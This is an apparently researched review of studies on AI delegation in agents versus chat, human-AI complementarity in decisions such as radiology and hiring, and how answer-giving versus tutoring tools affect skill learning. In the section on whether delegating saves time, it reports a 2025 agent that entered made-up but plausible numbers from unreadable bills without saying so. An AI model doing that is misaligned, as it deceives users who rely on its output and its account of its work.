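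*Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026), the March edition, reports that the automated share of API use stayed at about three quarters in November and then "decreased sharply" in February. PPC Land attributes the drop to a shift in how workflows are classified. A change in the sample could also have caused it. The API data include sessions from Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, which made up a large share of the traffic by February. Claude Code splits a coding job into many small calls, and the Index labels each call as a separate task. A programmer is often present, asking questions and changing course. Adding many such sessions could lower the automated share even if no firm had put a person back into an automated process.

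The 2026 figures are therefore poor evidence that people have started to delegate less. They are better for comparing products at one point in time, using the same classifier.

### Claude Code compared with chat and Cowork

In its June 2026 edition, Anthropic sorted conversations by what they produced, such as a script, a translation or a presentation, and compared the autonomy scores in Claude Code with those in chat and Cowork. People also use Claude Code for more than writing code. In Anthropic's separate study of Claude Code sessions, 13 percent produced analysis or prose, and another 14 percent were for planning or exploring.

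Autonomy was higher in Claude Code for 26 of the 31 kinds of output. The average difference was 0.37 points on the five-point scale, and for scripts and code snippets it was 0.53. About two thirds of the average difference, or about 0.25 points, arose because people delegated more when doing the same tasks in Claude Code. The rest arose because people use Claude Code more for outputs that leave many choices open. A website, for example, leaves more to Claude's judgement than a translation, which mostly follows from the original text.

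The difference is clearest for blog posts. The median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produced one had a single human prompt. Anthropic found that the requests themselves were similar.

That contrast probably exaggerates the difference in steering. In some of the 13 rounds, the user may only be supplying material, such as notes that an agent would have found in a folder. A Claude Code user may also have put instructions about style and format in a file that the agent reads at the start of every session, and a count of prompts misses that steering. The transcript also doesn't show whether the user later rewrote the post.

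Differences in which model people used could also explain some of the gap. People used Opus, Anthropic's more capable family of models, in 54 percent of Claude Code sessions but only 10 percent of chat and Cowork conversations, and they may delegate more to a better model. But among conversations that used the Sonnet family, Claude Code still scored 0.26 points higher. Anthropic concludes that the product probably matters more than the model. However, the Sonnet comparison doesn't adjust for differences in tasks. If differences in output also account for a third of the gap among Sonnet users, only about 0.17 points would remain.

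Anthropic groups Cowork with chat, although Cowork, like Claude Code, is an agent product in which Claude can work by itself for hours. The 0.37-point gap is therefore between Claude Code and a mixture of chat and another agent. If Cowork users delegate more than chat users, as seems likely, the gap between Claude Code and chat alone is wider than 0.37 points.

The scores are also Claude's own judgements. Anthropic checked its classifiers against a human researcher's ratings on a small set of transcripts and describes them as accurate in direction but not exact. A classifier may give a transcript a high score just because one human prompt is followed by a long stretch of work by the AI, even if the prompt was detailed.

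People can be more involved in a task even when the AI does more of the work. In chat and Cowork, users took 1.53 times as many turns in conversations about the tasks of better-paid occupations as in those about the tasks of the lowest-paid third, and Claude wrote 1.34 times as much per reply.

### Whether the interface causes the delegation

People can choose an agent because they already intend to delegate the work. Suppose a worker does 100 tasks a month in a chat product, delegating 50 of them completely and working through the other 50 with the model. Her firm then gives her an agent, and she moves 30 tasks to it, including 27 that she was already delegating. She now delegates in 90 percent of her agent sessions (27 of 30) and 33 percent of her chats (23 of 70). The agent appears to have a large effect on delegation, although she delegates the same 50 tasks as before.

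Real users seem to sort their work this way. Data analysis accounted for 48.1 percent of researchers' Claude Code sessions but 33.7 percent of their Claude sessions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026). Coding has also been moving out of the chat product. Between August 2025 and February 2026, the share of computing and mathematical tasks fell by 18 percent in Claude.ai and rose by 14 percent in the API. If programmers first moved the tasks that were easiest to delegate, the remaining conversations would look more collaborative, which could have contributed to the rise in augmentation in chat.

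Some of the difference in delegation between two products may come from who uses them, since people delegate differently even within one product. People who had used Claude for at least six months were less likely than newer users to give it directive tasks and more likely to iterate, which contradicted Anthropic's earlier guess that experienced users would automate more. Users in countries where few people use Claude tend to delegate whole tasks more often, even after Appel and colleagues adjust for the tasks involved. Among about 9,700 users who answered an Anthropic survey, women used Claude Code less than men in similar occupations, and their share of automated sessions was 7.3 percentage points lower.

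Comparing only blog posts across the two interfaces rules out the possibility that Claude Code scores higher merely because people use it to build websites. But people may still use Claude Code for routine product announcements and the chat window for personal writing in which they care about every sentence. Anthropic found that the requests were similar, which makes this less likely, but a request may not show how much the person cares about the result.

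The interface itself probably still has some effect on how much people delegate. A chat model stops after each reply until the person responds, while an agent keeps working unless the person stops it. Someone who is busy or mildly dissatisfied will make more corrections when the software is already waiting for them. Because an agent can access files, people can also hand over whole tasks that they would have to give a chat model piece by piece. Together with the gap for similar outputs, these differences make it likely that agents lead people to delegate more, but the usage data cannot establish how much more.

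Following the same people through a change of interface would be more informative. Programmers would be good subjects, because many of them have gone from autocomplete to chat to agents within a few years. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) partly does this. It tracked Anthropic's employees over time and found that the same employee's output rose as they adopted new AI tools. Comparing employees with their earlier selves removes the effect of lasting differences between people, such as skill or enthusiasm. But employees may adopt a tool just when they have work that suits it, and the models were improving during the same months. Output also differs from delegation, since a programmer can produce more code while still making every design decision. A company-wide count of hours is a more direct measure of delegation. By August 2026, interactive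 agents at Anthropic were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee, but that count does not separate the effect of the agents' interface from that of better models.

An experiment could test how chat and agent interfaces affect how much people delegate. Researchers would give the same workers a series of comparable tasks, randomly assign chat or an agent to each task, and keep the model and the available files the same. They would then count the choices each worker left to the AI, since the number of prompts is a poor measure of delegation. A third version, an agent that pauses after every step, would help show whether people delegate more because agents keep working without pausing or because agents can access the files.

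### Whether handing over more saves time

If agents lead people to delegate more, it matters whether delegating speeds up their work. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, October 2025) compared people and agents on 16 tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. The researchers collected 48 recordings of human work, from three qualified freelancers hired for each task, and 64 recordings from four agent set-ups. A program logged every click and keystroke along with screenshots, and a language model grouped these into steps such as cleaning the data or making the slides.

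The freelancers could use any tools they liked, and about a quarter of the recordings included AI use. Wang and colleagues classified this use as augmentation when someone gave the AI one step, such as suggesting ideas for a logo, and as automation when someone relied on it for the whole task. People who used AI for augmentation worked 24.3 percent faster than those who used no AI, while people who used it for automation worked 17.7 percent slower than those who used none.

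The work also changed. Two people working without AI shared 84 percent of their steps on average. People who used AI for one step shared 76.8 percent of their steps with those who worked without it. People who automated the whole task shared 40.3 percent, because they mostly reviewed and debugged what the AI had built instead of building things themselves.

The 17.7 percent slowdown is weak evidence about automation in general. A quarter of the 48 recordings is about 12, and three quarters of those were augmentation, which leaves about three people who automated a whole task. These people also chose to automate, so the selection problem applies here too. Wang and colleagues suggest that the freelancers who relied on AI for everything may have had less expertise, and less expert people would probably have been slower anyway. They also attribute the slowdown to time spent checking and correcting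 the AI's work, which can take longer than doing the task by hand.

Correcting took so long partly because the agents of 2025 made serious mistakes. On tasks that both completed successfully, agents needed 88.3 percent less time than people, but their success rates were 32.5 to 49.5 percent lower. One agent could not read the amounts on some scanned bills, so it entered made-up but plausible numbers in a spreadsheet without mentioning it. Wang and colleagues had more success dividing a task between a person and an agent. In a data analysis task that the agent had failed, a person gathered the right files, and the agent then did the analysis correctly, 68.7 percent faster than the person working alone. This was a single demonstration, but it fits the finding that people gained time by handing over steps rather than whole tasks.

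Newer agents have probably made it more worthwhile to delegate whole tasks. The set-ups that Wang and colleagues could inspect ran on GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and agents have since become far more successful at the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. People spend less time on repairs when an agent fails less often, so delegating a whole task may well save time now, even where it slowed a freelancer in 2025. The rising output of Anthropic's employees also suggests this, although they work for the company that makes the agents and has rebuilt its work around them.

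Better agents produce more output, but people don't read it any faster. Wilmers and colleagues estimate that even Anthropic's non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents write. The time people save by delegating therefore depends increasingly on how much of the output they are willing to leave unread.

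## How the display of AI advice changes what people add to it

To improve on an AI's recommendations, a person reviewing them needs information the AI lacks, such as what a customer said on the phone yesterday, and must recognise when that information justifies overruling the AI. When both conditions hold, the person and the AI together can do better than either alone, which researchers call complementarity. The way a tool displays its advice mostly affects whether people overrule it in the right cases.

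### What over-reliance and distrust cost

Suppose a worker and an AI separately decide the same 100 refund requests, and the AI gets 80 right and the worker 70. The only possible answers are "approve" and "refuse", so the two always agree when both are wrong. The table shows how many requests the worker gets right after seeing the AI's answers, depending on what the worker does when the two disagree.

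| | Requests | Accepts the AI's answer | Keeps own answer | Picks at random | Always picks correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Only the AI right | 20 | 20 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Only the worker right | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total right** | 100 | 80 | 70 | 75 | 90 |

Over-reliance on the AI loses right answers among the 10 requests that only the worker would have got right, and unjustified distrust loses them among the 20 that only the AI would have got right. A worker who picks at random between their own answer and the AI's does worse than the AI alone. To improve on the AI, the worker has to be right in more than half of the cases where they overrule it, because overruling it correctly adds one right answer and overruling it mistakenly removes one. Even a perfect display cannot add more than 10 right answers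 to the AI's 80.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment in which adding people to an AI raised accuracy on a task where people were better than the AI and lowered it on one where they were worse. Both tasks used the same interface and pool of participants, and the AI was 73 percent accurate on each. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 percent alone and 69 percent with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. In identifying birds, people scored 81 percent alone and 90 percent with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves.

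### Experiments with older AI

Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 comparisons of people alone, AI alone and the two together, from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The experiments mostly tested AI that classified or predicted things rather than AI that wrote text. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

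The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, the combination outperformed them by 0.46, but when the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 compared with the AI alone. Combinations did worse on decision tasks. They showed a gain of 0.19 on tasks that involved creating something, though this came from only 34 comparisons and could be due to chance. In more than 95 percent of the systems, the AI gave its input and a person made the final decision. Only three experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of the task, so the average provides little evidence about that arrangement.

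A large experiment helps explain the losses. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. The researchers varied whether the radiologists saw an AI's estimate of the probability of each condition, and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, which the AI never had. They measured accuracy against the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

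The AI was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists. When they saw its estimates, their own moved 18 percent closer to the AI's, but they were no more accurate on average and took 4 percent longer. Seeing the clinical history reduced their average error by 4 percent, so it gave them useful information that the AI did not have. The AI's advice made them more accurate when it predicted with high confidence that a condition was absent, and less accurate when its prediction was uncertain.

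To find out why, the researchers fitted a model of how radiologists combine evidence:

final belief = b × (AI's evidence) + d × (own evidence)

Each term is in log odds. An ideal reasoner would set both b and d to 1 and count only the part of the AI's evidence that was new. The radiologists' b was 0.26 and their d was 0.88, so they gave the AI far too little weight. They also treated its estimate as an independent second opinion, although both opinions came partly from the same X-ray. When the AI's estimated probability of a condition was between 20 and 60 percent, the radiologists raised their own estimates, although an ideal reasoner would on average have lowered them.

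Telling radiologists to trust the AI more would correct only the first mistake. Based on how the radiologists behaved, Agarwal and colleagues calculated that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who does not see its prediction.

Radiologists may behave differently after using a tool for a while. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, tracked more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced an AI that detects blood clots in the lungs. Radiologists at first rejected 30 percent of the clots it flagged, but only 12 percent by the second year. They may have learned when the AI was reliable, or stopped looking as closely. Patient mortality did not change, which is mildly reassuring, although deaths are an imprecise measure of diagnostic mistakes.

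In the same hospitals, the number of scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled, while the total rose by only 16 percent. So fewer radiologists were presumably reading these scans each month, but the hospitals may have moved the others to different work.

### Results with newer models

Language models can do far more than the classifiers in the early experiments, but the average result has hardly changed. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) analyzed 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, all on generative AI. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. AI agents found and read the papers, and the researchers checked 30 papers at each stage. Only 171 of the comparisons included the AI working alone, so there is much less evidence on whether people help the AI than on whether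 AI helps people.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, show that people can have little room to improve on an AI's answers. They gave GPT-5-mini and more than 420 people recruited online questions on topics including general knowledge, long documents and deception. For each question, software then chose either the AI's answer or the people's, based on how confident each was. The AI alone scored 68.9 percent and the combination 69.3 percent. The AI was wrong and the people right on only 8.9 percent of questions, so even software that always chose correctly between the two answers would have scored only about 78 percent.

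The software could not find those questions because GPT-5-mini was about as confident when wrong as when right. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) reports a similar problem with Gemini and Sonnet models. On one set of 717 questions, Sonnet alone scored 53.4 percent, and so did the best method of choosing between Sonnet's answers and people's. Choosing perfectly between them would have scored 70.4 percent.

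*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) reports a better result. Participants made inventory decisions with conventional planning software, and some also saw a language model's proposal. Those who saw the proposal did about 10 percent better than whichever did better alone, people without the language model or the language model without people. People and language models can therefore do better together than either does alone, but a firm cannot assume this will happen just because it gives a person a language model.

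### Asking for the person's judgement first

If people accept advice out of habit, a tool can interrupt the habit. Designs that do this are called cognitive forcing. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three of them in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) with 199 participants, who looked at photographs of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75 percent of the photographs.

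Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. The forcing designs made people answer first and then revise, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click a button to see it. These three designs worked about equally well. The table shows how often people identified the right ingredient.

| | Right, all photographs | Right when the AI was wrong | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
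|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% | – |
| Advice shown immediately | 56% | 8% | 64% |
| Cognitive forcing | 57% | 27% | 48% |

Forcing made people much better at resisting wrong advice, though they still did far worse than people who saw no advice. But it did not improve their overall accuracy. The averages imply that accuracy fell from about 72 to 67 percent when the AI was right, so forcing also led people to reject good advice. Someone who copied the AI every time would have scored 75 percent.

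People also found the designs that forced them to think more complex, and gave the lowest ratings to those that best protected them from wrong advice. The benefit was larger for people who enjoy demanding mental work. A 30-second delay also matters in a busy workplace. A support worker who handled 200 cases a day would spend 100 minutes waiting, unless there was something else to do during each delay. A firm might accept that for decisions about surgery but not for small refunds.

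Answering first also gives people a view of their own to defend. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examined how often 27 participants switched to the AI's answer when it differed from theirs. They switched 81.8 percent of the time when they were least confident in their own answer, and 35.9 percent when they were most confident. Keeping an answer out of confidence is sensible only if confident people are usually right. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) found in an online fact-checking experiment that people gave the AI too little weight, mainly because they overestimated their own accuracy. A design that strengthens such people's attachment to their first answer could lead them to give the AI even less weight.

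### Showing how confident the AI is

A confidence score could help people decide which answers to check, provided that the AI is less confident when it is wrong. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5-mini's scores were not lower when it was wrong, so displaying them would have done little to help people find its mistakes.

The radiologists misused the AI's uncertain probabilities even though the AI was quite accurate. High confidence can cause a different problem. In the fact-checking experiment, people put in less effort when the AI appeared confident, which saves time if the AI is right but removes a check if it is wrong. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants were also more confident in their own decisions when the AI was more certain.

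A general warning is easier to provide than a score for every answer, but gives people even less information about which answers to trust. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) tested warnings about the risks of using language models for health information on 500 participants. The warnings lowered trust, but participants felt no more confident about when to rely on the models. In terms of the refund table, a warning may lead a worker who accepts every answer to reject more of them, without helping the worker pick the right ones to reject.

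### Showing explanations

In the meal experiment, everyone who received the AI's advice also received an explanation. When the AI was wrong, people who immediately saw both found the right ingredient only 8 percent of the time. Designers had hoped that explanations would let people see where an AI's reasoning had gone wrong, but Buçinca and colleagues argue that people rarely work through each explanation and may take its mere presence as a sign that the AI is competent.

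Explanations made no significant difference in Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 analysis, but in the 2026 analysis people gained more from AI that gave explanations. That comparison is exploratory, since the experiments with explanations may have differed in other ways. It also measures the gain over people working alone, so a person's score rises if an explanation persuades them to copy a better AI more often, even though they have added nothing of their own.

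Xu and colleagues found signs that showing people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, mostly helped them recognise the AI's correct answers and did much less to help them catch its mistakes. On the questions where the AI was least confident, people's accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 percent, just above the AI's own 37.7 percent. But it rose by 17.4 points where the AI's answer was right, and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where it was wrong.

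### Giving advice where the person needs it

Most recommendation software gives the answer that would be best if nobody could change it. Bryce McLaughlin and Jann Spiess argue that this is the wrong target when a person makes the final decision. Their model, in McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, describes each case that comes with a recommendation as

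Y(D) = Y(A) + C × (Y(R) − Y(A))

Here D is the final decision, A is what the person would decide if the software made no recommendation in that case, R is the recommendation, and Y is the value of the outcome. C is 1 if the person follows the recommendation and 0 if they ignore it. The model assumes that people never do the opposite of what the software recommends. If C is 0, or if R and A are the same, the recommendation changes nothing. Advice can be highly accurate and still worthless if it is right only in cases the person would have got right anyway.

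McLaughlin and Spiess tested the idea with 1,083 people, who each decided whether to hire 25 imaginary applicants. Participants knew which role each applicant wanted, while the algorithm used only the applicant's personality type, from A to E. All the engineering applicants were good, compared with 60 percent of sales applicants and 40 percent of communications applicants. Either piece of information alone was enough to get 76 percent of decisions right.

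The ordinary algorithm recommended hiring type E applicants, because at least half of them were good. But the good ones included engineers, whom participants already knew to hire. Most of the sales and communications applicants of type E were bad. The complementary algorithm therefore recommended rejecting type E and relied on participants to overrule it for engineers. The two algorithms gave the same advice on the other four types.

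| Advice | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| None | 69.5% |
| Ordinary algorithm | 76.2% |
| Ordinary algorithm, silent on two types | 78.8% |
| Complementary algorithm | 81.6% |
| Complementary algorithm, silent on two types | 80.1% |

Changing the algorithm's advice on one personality type raised participants' accuracy by more than five points, making them more accurate than either they or the algorithm were alone. The complementary algorithm would have rejected good engineers if used as an automatic rule, but it worked as advice because participants had useful knowledge and mostly applied it where it was needed. Withholding advice on some applicants improved results with the ordinary algorithm but made no clear difference with the complementary one. A perfectly rational participant would have done best with the complementary algorithm that withheld advice on two types, making one mistake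 in 25, so real people may have found the simpler version easier to use.

The experiment made the designer's job unusually easy because McLaughlin and Spiess knew exactly what participants knew, and participants could look up how good the applicants for each role were and how the algorithm worked. A company would have to use records to learn where its managers tend to make mistakes. McLaughlin and Spiess show that if people are more willing to take advice in cases they would otherwise get wrong, a developer can do this by training the algorithm on those people's past mistakes.

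### When advice changes what people want

A worker may follow advice they believe is wrong because overruling it is personally risky. In *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022), a recommendation changes the decision-maker's preferences as well as their beliefs. A judge may fear the reaction if they release a defendant whom the software recommended jailing and the defendant then commits a crime. People may also treat the recommendation as a default and feel a loss more strongly after departing from it.

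Suppose that refusing an honest customer's refund costs a firm $50 and paying a fraudulent one costs it $100. The firm does best if the worker pays whenever the probability of fraud is at most

50 / (50 + 100) = 33 percent.

Now the AI recommends refusing, and the worker expects to be blamed for overruling it if the claim turns out to be fraudulent. If the blame feels as bad as losing another $100, the worker will pay only when the probability is at most

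50 / (50 + 100 + 100) = 20 percent.

A worker who has considered the AI's advice and puts the probability at 25 percent will refuse the refund, even though the firm would want to pay it. The firm then gets no benefit from the worker's knowledge. A clearer explanation or a better confidence score would not solve this, because the worker has already judged the case correctly.

In the model, software should make a recommendation less often when people are reluctant to overrule it. It can also show "don't know" in borderline cases, or withhold its risk score, which loses some information but frees people to use their own. Managers could also make overruling easier by judging the decision on what the worker knew at the time. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment gave the AI too little weight, but they were reading old cases and could not harm a patient or be blamed by a hospital.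 Doctors who fear a lawsuit might defer to the same AI too much.

### When the AI does better alone

In *Designing AI That Keeps Human Decision-Makers in Mind* (McDowell, 2025), Spiess calls the debate about whether AI is better than people "really misplaced" and says the question should be which uses of AI complement people. But if a display only helps people match the AI, a firm could save their wages by running the AI alone. The review *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) concludes that when AI is already better than people at a decision with a checkable answer, people have repeatedly made the result worse, unless someone deliberately designed the collaboration to prevent this.

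The most promising designs also have people make fewer decisions, though people remain useful. For the one lung condition that Agarwal and colleagues analysed most closely, the best policy involved radiologists in about half of cases, even when a missed diagnosis was extremely harmful. In the fact-checking experiment, the best policy was to let the AI decide when it was confident and give people the rest. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky recommend showing people the AI's prediction in those uncertain cases, but found that this added almost nothing to the benefit of dividing up the work, so the choice of who decided mattered more than the display.

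These experiments measure single decisions, and Agarwal and colleagues point out that AI could take over such decisions from radiologists and still complement them in the job as a whole. Within a single decision, though, what a person adds depends on knowing things the AI doesn't, and that can change. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) make the overlap between human and AI knowledge central to whether people and AI should work together or the AI should work alone. The radiologists' advantage was the clinical history, which developers had left out of the AI's training because privacy rules and practical obstacles made it hard to get. If a hospital gave the AI the same records, the radiologists would have less to add, however well the screen displayed the AI's advice.

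## How tools that give answers and tools that teach affect workers' skills

People can correct an AI's answer only if they know the work, and they mostly learn the work by doing it. For example, a new support worker might get a complaint that an invoice shows the wrong tax. Without AI, she guesses at a cause, checks the account, finds that she was wrong and tries again. By the time she fixes the invoice, she knows more about how the billing system works. If a tool shows her the right reply immediately, the customer gets help sooner, but the worker may learn little beyond that one reply.

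Psychologists distinguish performance, which is how well someone does a task now, from learning, which is what they can still do later without help. An AI tool can raise performance while reducing learning.

A worker who has not learned the job is easier to replace, because almost anyone could pass on the AI's answers. They are also worse at catching the AI's mistakes. In the earlier refund example, a reviewer who prevented 60 errors a month was worth their $5,000 wage. If the reviewer's knowledge faded until they caught only 45, they would save the firm $4,500, which is less than their wage, and the firm would do better to let the AI decide alone.

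### A chatbot and a tutor in a Turkish high school

The clearest comparison of an answering tool with a teaching tool comes from a school. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024; journal version 2025), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, gave nearly 1,000 students one of two maths tools or none. Dolan (2026), in *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, describes the four 90-minute sessions, in which a teacher explained a topic, the students practised, and they then took an exam on similar problems without laptops, books or notes. Both the practice and the exam counted towards their grades.

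During practice, a control group had only textbooks and notes. A second group had GPT Base, which worked like the ordinary ChatGPT of 2023. The third had GPT Tutor, which had the same interface but used hidden instructions that teachers had helped write. These instructions gave the AI the correct solution to each problem and directed it to offer step-by-step hints instead of answers.

During practice, students with GPT Base scored 48 percent higher than the control group, which never had AI, and students with GPT Tutor scored 127 percent higher. On the exam, the GPT Base group scored 17 percent lower than the control group, while the GPT Tutor group scored about the same. GPT Tutor's hidden instructions prevented the harm, but they did not help students learn more than they would have from a textbook.

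Most students with GPT Base just asked for the answer. The chatbot was right only 51 percent of the time, and students often copied its mistakes. GPT Tutor was more accurate and also withheld answers, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of these two differences. Some of the 17 percent drop may have come from learning wrong methods rather than from missing practice. Today's models would make far fewer mistakes in school maths, but students who copy correct answers still get no practice.

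The students with GPT Base wrongly thought they had learned as much as everyone else, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done better in the exam than they had. Workers and their managers could also misjudge how much the workers have learned if they go by work done with the tool.

### Learning a new programming library

Unlike students, who practise in order to learn, workers usually have to learn while getting something done. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a study for Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recreated this situation by having 52 programmers use Trio, a Python library that none of them had used before. Trio provides ready-made code for programs that do several things at once.

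The programmers had 35 minutes to write a timer that printed each passing second while other parts of the program ran, and a function that retrieved records and handled missing ones. Half of them, chosen at random, could use a chat assistant built on GPT-4o, which had access to their code and would write the complete solution if asked. Everyone was told to work as fast as possible. They then took a quiz, without AI, that tested whether they could find errors, read code and explain the concepts behind the library.

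The programmers with AI averaged 50 percent on the quiz, compared with 67 percent for those without it, according to Anthropic's summary. Shen and Tamkin report a slightly smaller gap of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. The AI users finished about two minutes sooner on average, but this difference could be due to chance. Some of them spent up to 11 minutes composing questions for the assistant. All the AI users finished both tasks, while four of the 26 programmers without AI ran out of time on the second.

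The widest gap was in debugging, or finding out why code fails. Programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them alone, which probably taught them to debug. Debugging is also one of the skills people most need to check AI-written code.

Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the programmers' screens and sorted the AI users into six patterns.

| How people used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
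|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Started with a question or two, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it check and fix their code again and again | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

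The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 69 percent, roughly the same as programmers without AI. Shen and Tamkin did not assign people to these patterns at random, so we can't conclude from these scores that asking for explanations protects learning. Programmers who were more curious, or who understood Trio sooner, may have asked better questions and would have done well with any tool. The comparison is also between the more engaged half of the AI users and everyone in the other group, including people who made little effort. And each pattern includes only two to seven people.

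Researchers could test whether how programmers use an assistant affects what they learn by randomly giving some an assistant that only explains and others one that only writes code. Shen and Tamkin expect autocomplete and agents to reduce learning more than chat does, because composing a question makes people think about the problem. They did not test this, but if they are right, people learn least with the interfaces in which they delegate the most work.

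### What support workers learned from suggestions

A tool that supplies answers can also teach. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 customer support workers, most of them in the Philippines, as their company introduced an AI assistant in 2020 and 2021. The assistant, built on the language model GPT-3, read each chat with a customer and suggested replies and links to technical documents. Only the workers saw the suggestions, which they could send, edit or ignore. On average, they followed 38 percent of them. The assistant raised productivity by 15 percent. (Espinal Maya's figure of 14 percent comes from an earlier version of the study.)

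The developer had trained the assistant on past conversations labelled by outcome, giving extra weight to those of the best performers. Good support workers do many things they would find hard to put into a manual, such as asking more questions before proposing a solution. The assistant could learn these habits from transcripts and suggest them to a novice during a real conversation. The company's managers, by contrast, coached each worker once a week, had time to review only a few conversations, and often just told people to work faster.

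Workers in the least skilled fifth resolved 36 percent more queries an hour with the assistant. The most skilled fifth resolved no more than before, and their resolution rates and customer satisfaction fell slightly. New workers started at about 1.8 queries an hour and reached 2.5 in two months with the assistant, compared with eight to ten months without it.

The novices' faster start doesn't prove that they learned anything. Drivers who follow GPS directions learn less about the route than drivers who use a map. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore looked at how workers performed when technical faults cut off the suggestions for a few minutes to a few hours. If workers had merely been copying the suggestions, they should have slowed to their old speed.

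During outages, workers who had used the AI assistant finished chats roughly 15 to 25 percent faster than before they first had it. They were hardly any faster if the outage came after one month of use but clearly faster after three, which is consistent with gradual learning. The improvement appeared only among workers who had followed the assistant's suggestions closely from the beginning, and not among those who had often ignored them, even after months of use.

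This evidence is encouraging, but weaker than the evidence from the school experiment. Outages were rare, so the estimates are imprecise, and customers may have brought different problems during them. The researchers could measure only how long these chats took, not whether the worker solved the problem. They also did not choose at random who followed the suggestions, and workers who were keen to learn may have followed more of them.

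Three differences may explain why support workers learned by following suggestions while students were harmed by copying answers. Support workers immediately saw how the customer responded, so each suggestion worked as a small demonstration. They also still practiced without suggestions, because 30 to 40 percent of chats got none even when the system worked normally. And their assistant had learned from the company's best workers, whereas the students' chatbot was wrong about half the time. The study cannot show which of these differences mattered most.

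A later randomised experiment at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba also found that weaker support workers gained most from editable suggestions, at least in customer ratings. But *Generative AI in Action* (2026) leaves open whether workers there learned from the tool or lost skills over the long run. In *AI and jobs* (2025), del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues warn that novices' gains on simple tasks may come from "passive pasting", or submitting the AI's text unchanged.

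An experiment with 1,174 adults in Argentina suggests that whether people learn from AI or just paste its answers depends partly on their effort. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) asked participants to read several documents and answer an email from their boss about a business problem. Those with an AI assistant wrote much better answers. Immediately afterwards, all participants explained the cause of the problem and recalled details without AI, and those who had used AI did no worse than the others. Less educated participants who had used AI kept a small part of their gain.

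People who relied heavily on the assistant wrote good emails even when they put in little effort, but they did substantially better in the follow-up only if they had also worked hard on the task. Because the follow-up concerned the same business problem, participants could have done well by remembering the AI's diagnosis, so Cruces and colleagues don't treat it as a general test of skill.

### How teaching novices can make experience worth less

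The support assistant also made experienced workers' knowledge less scarce by passing it on. Before the assistant, a worker with eight to ten months' experience resolved 2.5 queries an hour, compared with 1.8 for a new worker, which gave the company a reason to pay more for experience. With the assistant, a new hire could reach 2.5 an hour in two months. Workers with more than a year in the job resolved no more queries than before, so they did not regain their lead.

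A tool that makes new hires productive sooner also makes experienced workers less costly to replace, so they have less bargaining power when they threaten to leave. Support centres in the United States spend an estimated $10,000 to $20,000 each time they replace someone, and the replacement takes months of practice to become fully productive. Novices benefit from the tool at first, but their new skills won't earn them much extra if every other user learns them as quickly. A tool can therefore be expertise-levelling even when it teaches people well.

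Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on individual wages or hiring, so it is unknown whether pay at this company changed. Managers estimated that bonuses for hitting performance targets made up 20 to 40 percent of a typical worker's pay. Novices may therefore have earned more straight away, unless the company raised the targets in response.

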